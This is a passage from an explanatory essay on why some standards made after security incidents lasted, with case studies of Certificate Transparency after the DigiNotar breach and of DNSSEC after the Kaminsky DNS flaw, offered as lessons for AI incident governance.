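# How past security incidents shaped which technical standards lasted, and what that predicts for AI

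## How an incident becomes a technical standard

A technical standard is a written technical or procedural rule meant for many organisations to follow in the same way. Standards govern how a web browser checks a site's identity, how a shop stores card numbers and what a software supplier must tell its customers. Many began as responses to an incident. Someone breached a system, or a system failed or acted outside its limits, and people who could respond learned of it.

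Some rules that follow an incident become lasting practice: years later, organisations still use them widely and correctly, and somebody acts on the output. Others become paperwork, and organisations comply by producing a document that changes nothing and that nobody checks or uses. Governments and companies withdraw some rules outright. The reasons for these different outcomes matter now for artificial intelligence because incidents in 2026 have begun to change how developers test and document their models. Computer security has a much longer record to learn from, and political scientists have studied the early part of the process by which incidents lead to standards since the 1980s.

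### From incident to mandate, and after

In the usual sequence, an incident becomes public, attention rises, and somebody investigates. Officials or companies choose a fix, and a party with power over the organisations concerned makes it compulsory, which turns the standard into a mandate. The organisations more or less comply. Some years later somebody revises the rule, often because a new incident has exposed a gap in it.

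Real cases often don't follow that order. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States Congress passed the Patriot Act, which changed criminal law and intelligence gathering, before any commission of inquiry existed. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) points out that the official 9/11 Commission began more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004. By then the new Department of Homeland Security had already opened. Investigation also depends on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that most official definitions cover only harm that has happened, which leaves out near-misses, events that almost became incidents.

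Parties other than governments can also impose mandates. A browser maker can refuse to trust websites that break its rules. A card network can write security requirements into the contracts that let shops take cards, and a large buyer can put them into its purchasing terms. Each is a gatekeeper, meaning it can deny a product or an organisation access to something it needs.

Which fix wins also depends on who mandates it. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. The federal laws that followed dealt with harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security, which Birkland describes as "two things that Congress could actually legislate about". Technical rules will probably follow the same pattern, with browser makers choosing requirements that a browser can check and procurement offices choosing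 ones that a supplier can sign.

A flawed standard can survive if its designers left room to repair it. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a study for the Internet Architecture Board of why some internet protocols spread and others do not, gives early Wi-Fi as an example. Wi-Fi spread despite flaws in its encryption because later versions could correct them.

### Policy windows and focusing events

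Most accounts of why an incident makes new rules possible start from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and published the results in 1984. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams". The problem stream contains the conditions that officials treat as needing action, the policy stream contains the proposals that specialists develop and argue over, and the politics stream contains elections, the public mood and interest-group pressure. Occasionally the three come together briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window. People he called policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and reputation in a favoured proposal, use the window to attach it to the problem of the moment.

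*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that specialists have to prepare fixes before a problem gets attention, because attention moves on too quickly for anyone to design a serious fix from scratch. They circulate papers, testify at hearings and trim the proposal until it looks feasible and affordable. Then, in Kingdon's words, they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Some of these fixes began as answers to a different problem.

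Kingdon's account implies that a fix takes a long time to prepare and is then adopted suddenly. It also implies that most incidents change nothing, because most windows for action close before anyone uses them. When officials do act, it implies that they choose a fix that is ready over a better one that needs two more years of work. Sustained attention may also depend on having a fix ready, since officials are more willing to dwell on a problem when they know that a solution exists.

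Thomas Birkland asked a narrower question, about the events themselves. Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and tightened the term. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper of which Birkland is a co-author, restate the definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, and the harm falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will command. (A computer breach fits less neatly than an oil spill. The victim may discover it months late and tell officials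 well before the public.)

According to Birkland, the effects of an event show up within roughly two years, if at all, though attention can fade much faster. DeLeo and colleagues report research in which single events tended not to create opportunities for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem did. But one event can be enough when a proposal is already stalled. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

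Birkland, too, expects old ideas to dominate. The September 11 hijackers got small weapons through airport checkpoints and then got through cockpit doors that did not lock. The attacks revived a backlog of aviation security proposals that went well beyond checkpoints and doors, from bomb detectors to controls on airport staff, and most had been live issues for years. Birkland hypothesizes from this that the range of proposed fixes generally widens right after an event, then narrows as costs become visible and political limits take hold. Supporters of change therefore have reason to push all their proposals at once, while opponents have reason to wait.

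The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Kingdon would look at how ready the fix was when attention arrived. Birkland would also look at the event itself and at whether organised groups were ready to exploit it. Neither account is precise. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) found 334 articles applying Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, and acknowledges the complaint that researchers define and measure its key concepts inconsistently.

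Some evidence also suggests that bigger shocks do not bring more reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. They compared changes in governments' own scores, from 1 to 5, for progress on 22 disaster-reduction activities with how frequent and severe floods, storms and other natural hazards had been relative to each country's history. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Because governments scored themselves and national disaster policy is quite different from a technical standard, the result does not carry over directly, but it makes it hard to believe that a large enough shock produces reform by itself.

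### A four-part test of success

Kingdon and Birkland mostly explain how governments come to take up a rule, not what organisations do with it five years later. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of this literature for the Brookings Institution, treats implementation as a separate phase with its own obstacles. A new law also does not prove that anybody learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes. The book *Policy Shock*, on regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter regulatory standards.

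A test of success therefore has to look well past adoption. It has four parts:

1. Reach. How many of the organisations that the standard covers use it?
2. Correctness. How many of them use it correctly?
3. Persistence. Does use survive when attention fades?
4. Action. Does anyone act on the output, for instance by blocking a connection, refusing a purchase or repairing a fault?

Reach is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to overstate. Thaler and Aboba distinguish three ways a protocol can fail: manufacturers never build it into their products, nobody switches it on, or nothing uses it once it is running. Counting the products that support a standard would detect only the first failure. Thaler and Aboba also advise waiting, typically five to ten years, before calling a protocol a failure, so any verdict on recent rules is provisional. These rules include the supplier attestations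 (signed statements by software companies that they follow certain practices) that the American government introduced after the SolarWinds breach.

The difference between correctness and action comes from research on organisations. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes two gaps. In the gap between policy and practice, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In the gap between means and ends, the organisation carries out the rule faithfully, but the work has no clear connection to the goal. An inspector who checks only for compliance will miss the second gap. The paper argues that this gap is now the more common and consequential of the two, and that it diverts resources from an organisation's core goals.

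A requirement can do very well on reach, correctness and persistence and still not prevent a repeat of the incident that prompted it. Suppose an intruder steals patient records from a group of hospitals through a supplier's forgotten administrator account. The health ministry orders all 400 hospital suppliers to file a list every January of the accounts they hold on hospital systems, and it fines anyone who files late. Five years later, 392 suppliers still file, and an auditor who samples the lists finds nearly all of them accurate. But the lists go into a ministry archive that no hospital can see and no official reads. An engineer left one supplier three years ago, and the supplier has correctly listed the engineer's account in every filing since. The account still works, and another intruder uses it to break in.

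This standard is paperwork because it leads to no action. If the hospitals had received the lists and closed every account whose holder had left, the rule would have stopped the second theft with the same form, deadline and fine.

### Tooling, owner, enforcement

Three things might explain why some standards last, and each can be tested against the security record. The first is tooling, which is software that lets an organisation meet the standard automatically or with little effort. The second is an owner, an identifiable party that must do the work and takes the blame if it does not. The third is enforcement, a consequence that reliably follows when an organisation fails to meet the standard.

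Thaler and Aboba give some reason to take each of them seriously. They found that free code often matters more than technical merit, and they suggest it is why IPv4, the protocol that still carries much of the internet's traffic, beat IPX, which was in many ways the better design. They write that a protocol succeeds most easily when the people who must deploy it also gain the most from it. This is close to the idea of an owner, though an owner may bear the blame without getting the benefit. They also list incentives and penalties from "a government or other entity" among the ways to get a protocol adopted.

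Each explanation needs a score that an outsider could check against public facts, such as software release dates, the text of a rule or contract, and the record of fines and refusals.

| | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Free or built-in software does most of the work | Tools exist, but cover part of the task or need a lot of manual effort | Organisations do the work by hand |
| Owner | The rule or contract names one party that must do the work and answers for failure | Several parties share the duty, or the party doing the work is not the one that takes the blame | Nobody in particular has the duty |
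| Enforcement | Failure reliably brings a refusal, a fine or a lost sale | A penalty exists on paper, but comes rarely or late | Failure costs nothing |

The scores have to describe the situation when the mandate took effect. Software companies write tools for standards that are already succeeding, so scoring a standard ten years later would confuse the result with the cause.

Enforcement is also distinct from action, although the two can look alike. When a browser blocks a website over a bad certificate, the block both punishes the failure and acts on the output. In the hospital case, the ministry reliably fined late filers, so the requirement counts as enforced, but nobody used the lists. The fine depended on the filing date, which was what the ministry could see.

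These three factors may not fully explain which standards last. Thaler and Aboba rank two factors highest, that a protocol meets a real need and that early adopters benefit before everyone else has joined. A standard with good tools, a clear owner and firm enforcement could still struggle if it is useless until every organisation adopts it.

### Comparing rival fixes for the same failure

A single case of a standard lasting after a frightening breach reveals little about why it lasted. The reason could be the tools, the fear the breach caused, or something peculiar to the industry. Comparing cases can help separate these explanations. Nohrstedt and colleagues propose pairing countries with similar incomes and similar exposure to disasters but different amounts of policy change, such as Chile and Japan. The size of the shock is unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

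Security incidents allow closer comparisons, because one kind of failure often leads to several fixes. When an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued forged website certificates in 2011, for example, there were several competing defences, including Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. They addressed the same threat in the same industry, and mostly the same companies decided whether to adopt them. Each of the five security cases therefore compares two or more fixes for the same kind of failure.

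The match is only rough. Some fixes cost more than others, and one may be ready within months while another takes years, by which time attention has gone. The choice of cases also introduces selection bias. Birkland concedes this problem for disaster research in general, where scholars tend to pick fields in which disasters are common and known to matter. All five security cases involve incidents that produced a serious attempt at a fix, so they can help explain why one fix outlasted another, but not how often an incident produces no fix at all.

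## Forged web certificates after the DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens a secure website, it has to confirm that the server belongs to the site's owner and not to somebody tampering with the connection. It does this using a certificate, a small signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files and should first check that the applicant controls the name. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, called its trust store, and accepts a certificate only if an authority on the list has vouched for it.

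Any authority on the list can usually issue a certificate for any website. Even if a bank in Brazil buys its certificate from a careful American company, browsers will still accept a certificate for that bank from a careless authority. A break-in at one weak authority can therefore endanger any website.

### The breach at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that sold website certificates and also issued some of the certificates for the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, dates the first break-in to June 17, 2011, when an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers. By July 1 the intruder had reached the protected part of the network that held the certificate-issuing servers, and on July 10 the intruder issued the first forged certificate. The intruder eventually controlled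 all eight certificate-issuing servers. Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same servers.

DigiNotar detected the intrusion on July 19. It hired a security firm and revoked the forged certificates it knew about, but kept the breach secret. It had missed one that worked for any address ending in google.com. For weeks attackers used it to pose as Google to people in Iran, which could have let them read email and collect passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had sent DigiNotar requests to check whether the Google certificate was still valid, and traced 95% of them to Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since people can share an address or use several.

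A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack after seeing a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites used, and the DigiNotar certificate did not match. DigiNotar admitted the breach only after the user described the warning on a public forum, according to *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), an account by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The Dutch government learned of the breach on August 29, nearly six weeks after DigiNotar had. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* records that browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust stores and that the company went bankrupt.

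Browser makers could put a certificate authority out of business by no longer trusting its certificates, but they had no reliable way to learn when they should. Google had no control over what DigiNotar signed, and the intruder controlled the machines that held DigiNotar's signing records.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency puts a copy of that record where the authority, or anyone who breaks into it, cannot alter it. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, the project's own history, describes it as a response to DigiNotar and similar attacks. Google opened the first log in March 2013, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, released the specification that June. In the usual arrangement, a certificate goes through four steps:

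1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version of it to several public logs. This version contains a deliberate defect that stops browsers from accepting it.
2. Each log replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its public list. The authority copies the timestamps into the finished certificate and hands it to the website.
3. When a browser connects to the site, it checks the timestamps against the public keys of the logs it recognises. If the certificate has too few valid timestamps, the browser refuses the connection.
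4. Anyone can read the logs. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, look for certificates they never asked for. An owner who finds one can ask the authority to revoke it, and browser makers can drop an authority that misbehaves.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot quietly change or delete old ones. A structure called a Merkle tree makes this checkable. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The log hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's fingerprints together, does the same for C's and D's, and hashes those two results into a single fingerprint, the root. Altering A would change the root, so anyone who had saved the old root would notice.

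The tree also allows a short proof that a certificate is in the log. To prove that C is included, the operator supplies only D's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of A and B. Anyone holding C can then recompute the root and compare it with the log's root. The number of fingerprints needed grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

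If an intruder broke into another certificate authority like DigiNotar and forged a Google certificate, browsers would reject it unless it had timestamps from public logs. A certificate with those timestamps would appear in the logs, where Google could find it. To avoid both rejection and exposure, the intruder would also have to corrupt several logs run by different organisations. But the system doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and the forgery works until somebody notices it and gets it blocked.

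### The other fixes

Engineers standardised several other defences in the same years. Three of them dealt, like Certificate Transparency, with false certificates.

Key pinning made the protection that Chrome had built in for Google available to all websites. A site could send browsers a list of acceptable keys, and a returning browser would refuse any certificate that did not match. TLSA records similarly let a domain's owner publish the expected certificate or key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. They depend on DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS answers, which few domains had adopted. CAA records, also stored in the DNS, name the authorities that may issue certificates for a domain. An authority is supposed to check the record before it issues a certificate, and browsers ignore it. CAA can therefore prevent a mistake by an honest authority, but an intruder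 who controls the authority's servers, as at DigiNotar, can skip the check.

The two remaining defences, HSTS and downgrade protection, address different attacks. HSTS lets a site instruct browsers to use only encrypted connections, which defeats an attacker who tries to strip the encryption away. Downgrade protection counters an attacker who keeps interrupting a connection until the browser retries with an older, weaker version of the encryption protocol. The browser marks the retry, and a server that supports a newer version then refuses the connection.

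### What websites had adopted by 2017

Nearly six years after the breach, Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) measured how widely each defence was used in *Mission Accomplished?*. They started with 193 million domain names, about 58% of those then registered. They tried to open a secure connection to each site from Munich and Sydney, saved the certificate and any timestamps, and read the site's instructions to browsers. They then reconnected with an older protocol version to see whether the server would refuse, and looked up the DNS records separately. They also observed live traffic at three universities.

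The researchers used their own judgement to rate how much effort each defence required from a website's administrator, and the risk that a mistake would make the site unreachable.

| Defence | What it answers | Domains protected | Effort | Outage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade protection | Forced use of an older protocol | 49.2 million | None | Low |
| Certificate Transparency (timestamps in the certificate) | False certificates that nobody notices | 7.0 million | None | None |
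| HSTS | Stripped encryption | 0.9 million | Low | Low |
| Key pinning | Use of a false certificate | 6,616 | High | High |
| CAA | Issuance by an authority the owner did not choose | 3,057 | Medium | Low |
| TLSA | Use of a false certificate | 973 | High | Medium |

The defences that required the least work from administrators had spread furthest. Downgrade protection had been a standard for only two years, yet more than 96% of the secure sites tested handled it correctly. Amann and colleagues attribute this to OpenSSL and similar encryption libraries, which included it by default, so administrators only had to install a recent version. Downgrade protection guards against a different attack, so its success doesn't make it a better response to DigiNotar. But it does suggest that a standard can spread widely without enforcement if software includes it by default and administrators have little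 extra to do.

Key pinning had nearly the opposite incentives. A site lost nothing by ignoring it, but one that adopted it and then lost the pinned key could lock out returning visitors until the pins expired. An attacker who got between a site and its visitors could also lock them out by sending false pins. Administrators seem to have understood the danger, since the median site told browsers to remember its pins for a month, compared with a year for HSTS. About 86% of the sites that used pinning supplied at least one pin that matched a certificate they served. Among the rest, some administrators had copied the sample pins from the specification, and others had left placeholder text in place of a pin.

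Owners used about 79% of the TLSA records to authenticate certificates from outside the authority system, such as ones they had signed themselves. So even the figure of 973 probably overstates TLSA's use against forged certificates from trusted authorities.

Within Certificate Transparency, low effort for website administrators led to wide adoption only when certificate authorities did the work instead. A site can deliver the standard's timestamps in three ways. When the authority put them in the certificate, the administrator had nothing to do, and 7.0 million domains had them. Only 27,759 domains used the method that required the administrator to fetch the timestamps and configure the server to send them. The third method, a signed status message from the authority, also required little of the administrator, but only 191 domains used it, apparently because authorities rarely offered it.

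Most authorities were unwilling to include timestamps without outside pressure. Fewer than 7.5% of the certificates in the scan contained them. The share was above 99% among "extended validation" certificates, a more expensive kind that involves extra identity checks, probably because since 2015 Chrome had shown the name of the company behind the website in the address bar only if these certificates came with timestamps. The same authorities often sold both kinds, so a lack of software is a poor explanation for such a large gap. Symantec issued 67% of the certificates with embedded timestamps, and Google had ordered it to log all its certificates after Symantec had issued some improperly.

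Amann and colleagues caution that Certificate Transparency may be a special case because Google makes a very popular browser and runs some of the most visited websites, so it could supply both the browser and the server side of the system. A scan also can't show why administrators didn't adopt the other defences. Some may have weighed the effort and the risk, while others may not have cared or known about them.

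### Chrome's staged enforcement

*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) covers the browser's side, with usage data from Chrome. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and were studying their own employer's policy, though they report the policy's failures in some detail.

Google announced the rule for extended validation certificates in September 2013, with a deadline of January 2015. Most authorities did not begin embedding timestamps until the month before the deadline. The specification and the first logs had existed for well over a year by then, but it took a deadline and a modest penalty, the loss of the company name in the address bar, to get the authorities to act. Chrome softened the change by continuing to show the company name for a list of existing certificates that were already in the logs. At first that list covered more than 70%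 of connections that used extended validation.

In June 2016, Google Chrome extended its requirement for Certificate Transparency timestamps to new Symantec certificates. That October, Google said it would apply the rule to all newly issued certificates. It later postponed the deadline by six months, to April 2018, after hearing from certificate authorities, businesses and other browser makers. From late July 2018, Chrome blocked sites whose certificates were issued after April 30 without the required timestamps.

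In the week ending February 1, 2018, before the general rule applied, 63.2% of secure connections from Chrome already complied. Some of that was voluntary. Among compliant sites in a list of the 10,000 most popular, 42.4% used certificates that Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other businesses, had obtained for its customers. Cloudflare logged all of them although no browser required it for most. By the week ending September 2, the rule covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. (The two compliance figures have different denominators, so they do not mean that compliance rose from 63.2% to 99.5% in seven months.)

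Stark and colleagues credit much of this to the division of labour. A relatively small number of authorities had to change their systems, and millions of website owners got the protection without doing anything. They doubt that the 2015 rule would have worked so smoothly if each owner had needed to act. Enforcing the rule in stages also helped. When Chrome began enforcing it for Symantec, several popular sites broke because someone had selected a Symantec option that hid parts of the sites' names from the logs. The errors were confined to Symantec's customers, and most sites fixed them within weeks.

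The warnings worked less well. In September 2018, users clicked through Chrome's warning about missing timestamps 49.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for all bypassable certificate warnings. In an earlier week, they clicked through 4.9% of phishing and malware warnings. On Chrome's help forum, people tried to fix the problem by disabling antivirus software or switching to another browser. This matters because the sites behind the warnings tended to be sensitive. Eight of the ten sites that caused the most errors that week belonged to governments.

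Chrome's rule would protect users badly if violations were common, because half of them override the warning. It worked because it put pressure on certificate authorities, whose customers would not tolerate certificates that scared away visitors, so users rarely saw the warning. HSTS also reinforced the rule, since Chrome does not let users click past a certificate error on a site that has switched HSTS on.

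The dates partly fit Birkland's expectation that an event's effects appear within about two years. Google announced its first requirement roughly two years after the DigiNotar breach, but the general rule took effect almost seven years after it, long after public attention had moved on. A legislature would have had trouble sustaining a technical reform for that long, whereas a browser maker did not need to win a vote. It could still lose users to a browser that displayed fewer errors, which is one reason to move in stages.

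### Where the fixes stand in 2026

For several years, enforcement depended on Google and Apple. Apple began requiring timestamps for certificates issued after October 15, 2018, a few months after Chrome did. Mozilla had an experimental version in Firefox in 2018 but kept it switched off because it slowed the browser down. It announced enforcement in desktop Firefox in February 2025, more than 13 years after the DigiNotar breach (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*), and added Android phones that November (Mozilla, 2025, *Firefox for Android Release Notes*). Microsoft began distributing a list of recognised logs with Windows in June 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

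Google has also revised its rule, since Certificate Transparency, like early Wi-Fi, had room for repairs. In 2018 every certificate needed a timestamp from one of Google's own logs and another from somebody else's, which gave Google a permanent place in the system. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the timestamps can now come from any two log operators that Chrome recognises. Certificates valid for up to 180 days need timestamps from two logs, and longer-lived ones need three. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of logs has not been updated for 70 days, so that an old browser does not reject certificates recorded in newer logs.

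Certificate Transparency could also survive the failure of one of its logs. In February 2017, after an outage at its hosting provider, a log run by the company Venafi published two contradictory versions of its contents. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the contradiction, and Google disqualified the log. The effect on users was small, partly because Google's policy already required timestamps from more than one source.

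Others have since found new uses for the logs. For years, a browser checking whether a certificate had been revoked had to ask the authority that issued it, which was slow and revealed the user's browsing, or skip the check. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compact list of all the revoked certificates that appear in the logs. Firefox downloads updates to the list every 12 hours and checks each new connection against it on the user's machine. Because the list covers only logged certificates, Mozilla has its own reason to want the logs complete.

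Key pinning did not last. Google decided to deprecate it in Chrome, and Stark and colleagues suggest that low adoption, perhaps because pinning was difficult, contributed to that decision. On MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, the old address for key pinning now leads to *Certificate Transparency*. Pinning had caught the DigiNotar attack when Google's engineers maintained the pins for Google's own sites, but it failed when it depended on thousands of administrators who had less expertise and more to lose from a mistake.

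CAA survived because the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, required every authority to check for CAA records from September 8, 2017. Domain owners can still choose whether to publish one. Amann and colleagues found that the number of domains with CAA records among the 100,000 most popular more than doubled, from 102 in April 2017 to 216 on September 4, a few days before the rule took effect, but that was still only about one domain in 500.

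### Whether anyone acts on the logs

DigiNotar was the first certificate authority that browser makers removed from their trust stores for poor security. Such removals have since become fairly regular, at about one every 1.25 years according to *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?*, a post on the certificate blog Unmitigated Risk.

The logs have supplied evidence for several decisions to stop trusting an authority. Certificate Transparency lists WoSign, a Chinese authority that had backdated certificates, and Symantec, which had issued thousands improperly. Browsers stopped trusting both, and in 2019 they stopped trusting Certinomis, a French authority. Symantec is the most telling case because it was so large. Removing it forced a great many ordinary websites to replace their certificates, but every major platform still removed it.

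Browser makers also remove authorities for a record of poor conduct, even without a single dramatic incident. In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary by default. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* explains that authorities must show improvement after incidents, and that Google had lost confidence in these two. Browser makers can remove root certificates for routine reasons too. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*, Chrome was due to drop three DigiCert root certificates on July 1, 2026, under a rule that authorities must keep website certificates separate from other kinds. Website certificates issued from those roots before that date would stay valid until they expired.

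A more recent case had a milder ending. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 that Cloudflare had not requested. Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at that address, which millions of devices use. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that outsiders spotted the certificates in the public logs at the start of September 2025. Fina said its staff had entered the address by mistake during internal tests and had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but could not verify that explanation.

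The response was quick once Cloudflare knew about the certificates. Cloudflare alerted Microsoft on September 3, and about nine hours later Microsoft was blocking them. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. But the first certificate had appeared in the logs a year and a half earlier, and one of the later ones had stayed valid for more than three months. Cloudflare operates a log and sells a service that watches for such certificates. But its own alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, and its staff could not keep up with the volume of notices about its many domains, so it had left alerts off for some. It then misfiled the first two reports from outsiders. Browsers enforce the logging of certificates, but nobody has a duty to check the logs, and the checking failed here.

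Fina did not clearly lose anything either. Chrome, Firefox and Apple had never included it in their trust stores, so they had nothing to withdraw. Microsoft blocked the bad certificates but kept Fina on its list of trusted authorities. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Fina's own account on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Perincic lists as remedies staff training, a new outside audit and the error-checking software that Fina had previously failed to get working. The thread ran until March 2026 and records no removal of Fina from Microsoft's list.

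Cloudflare also considered itself lucky to have found out about the certificates at all. Most programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1 do not check for timestamps, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked with any of those programs that trusted Fina.

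## Attacks on internet names and routes

Certificates protect a connection only after the browser has found a server. To find one, a computer asks the domain name system (DNS) for the numerical address behind a name such as example.com, and a chain of networks then carries the traffic to that address. Engineers designed DNS and the system for routing traffic between networks in the 1980s, when the internet was small and its operators mostly trusted each other. Neither system could check whether the information it received was genuine.

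In February 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company took YouTube offline around the world by announcing a false route. That July, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky and a group of software makers disclosed a flaw that let attackers plant false addresses in the DNS. The long-term remedy in both cases was to add cryptographic signatures to the old protocol. The signatures for routes, called RPKI, now cover about 61% of routes for ordinary (IPv4) addresses. DNSSEC, the equivalent for names, is much older but covers about 7% of domains.

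### The Kaminsky flaw and its quick patch

A personal computer usually leaves DNS lookups to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver finds the address and keeps a copy in its cache for the next person who asks. An attacker who gets a false address into the cache can send all the resolver's users to the wrong server.

A resolver recognised a genuine reply mainly by a 16-bit number copied from its question. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), an attacker needed 32,768 guesses on average to hit the right number. The forged reply also had to arrive before the real one. If the real reply arrived first, the resolver stored it, and the attacker had to wait until that copy expired, often hours later, to try again.

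Kaminsky found a way for an attacker to try again immediately after a failed attempt. The attacker asks the resolver for names that nobody has looked up before, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com, and sends a burst of forged replies each time. Each forged reply refers the resolver to the attacker's server for all of example.com, so one correct guess gives the attacker control of that resolver's lookups for the entire domain.

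Software makers met secretly at Microsoft on March 31, 2008, and nearly all of them released patches on July 8, according to a timeline by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. Details of the flaw leaked on July 21, and working attack code appeared two days later. The patched resolvers sent each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for connections. A forged reply now had to match the port as well as the number, so an attacker needed roughly two billion guesses on average.

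Domain owners did not have to do anything, because resolver operators could install the patch like any other update. But the CERT Coordination Center warned that only a change to the protocol, such as DNSSEC, could fully prevent the attack, and that some office routers rewrote port numbers in ways that undid the protection. Internet Systems Consortium (2008), which makes the DNS server software BIND, called random ports a "temporary work-around" and DNSSEC "the only long-term fix", but admitted that deploying DNSSEC was not realistic in the short term.

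### How DNSSEC works

DNSSEC was exactly the kind of waiting solution that Kingdon described. Engineers had introduced it in 1997, more than a decade before Kaminsky's discovery gave it an urgent problem to solve. It works as follows:

1. Whoever runs the DNS servers for example.com creates a pair of keys, signs the domain's records with the private key and publishes the public one.
2. A fingerprint of the public key goes to the registrar, the company that sold the name. The registrar passes it to the registry, the organisation that runs .com.
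3. The registry publishes the fingerprint and signs it with .com's own key. The operators of the DNS root, at the top of the system, vouch for .com's key in the same way.
4. A resolver that knows the root's key follows the chain down to example.com. If a signature or fingerprint doesn't match, the resolver returns an error instead of an address.

Steps 1 to 3 are signing, and step 4 is checking, usually called validation. Different people decide whether to sign and whether to validate. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports that 36% of users had resolvers that validated signatures in 2025, and 7% of domains were signed with a complete chain. A single internet provider can change the share of users covered by a lot. When the Dutch provider KPN turned on validation,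 it covered 30 to 40% of the country's internet users at once, according to *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, from SIDN, the registry for the Dutch domain, .nl.

Validating resolvers still accept unsigned names, so a shop that never signs its .com name loses no visitors. A shop that signs but makes a mistake becomes unreachable for everyone who uses a validating resolver. Chrome, by contrast, blocks a shop whose certificate lacks the required timestamps.

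Such mistakes are easy to make. In 2010 the Internet Society, which promotes DNSSEC, was about to announce that it had signed its own domain when an engineer noticed that the published fingerprint was wrong. Someone had mistyped it while taking it down over the telephone. Changing keys is also risky. The chain breaks if an operator withdraws an old key before the registry has published the new fingerprint and resolvers have discarded the old fingerprint. SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics* notes that researchers have often found operators changing keys incorrectly, in the worst cases making the domain briefly unreachable. An owner whose own resolver does not validate may see a working website while a third of visitors see an error.

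### The order to sign .gov

About six weeks after the patches came out, the US Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC. Its memorandum M-08-23, *Securing the Federal Government's Domain Name System Infrastructure* (Evans, 2008), required the government to sign the .gov zone itself by January 2009 and agencies to sign all their .gov domains by December 2009. Agencies had two weeks to submit a draft plan. The office could move this quickly because it was widening federal security guidance from 2006, which already called for first steps towards DNSSEC on more sensitive systems.

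The memorandum set no penalty, but Evans told agencies that the budget office would track their progress through annual security reports. A year after the deadline, only 421 of 1,185 federal domains (36%) were using DNSSEC successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Internet security hits major milestone, as .com signs on* (2011).

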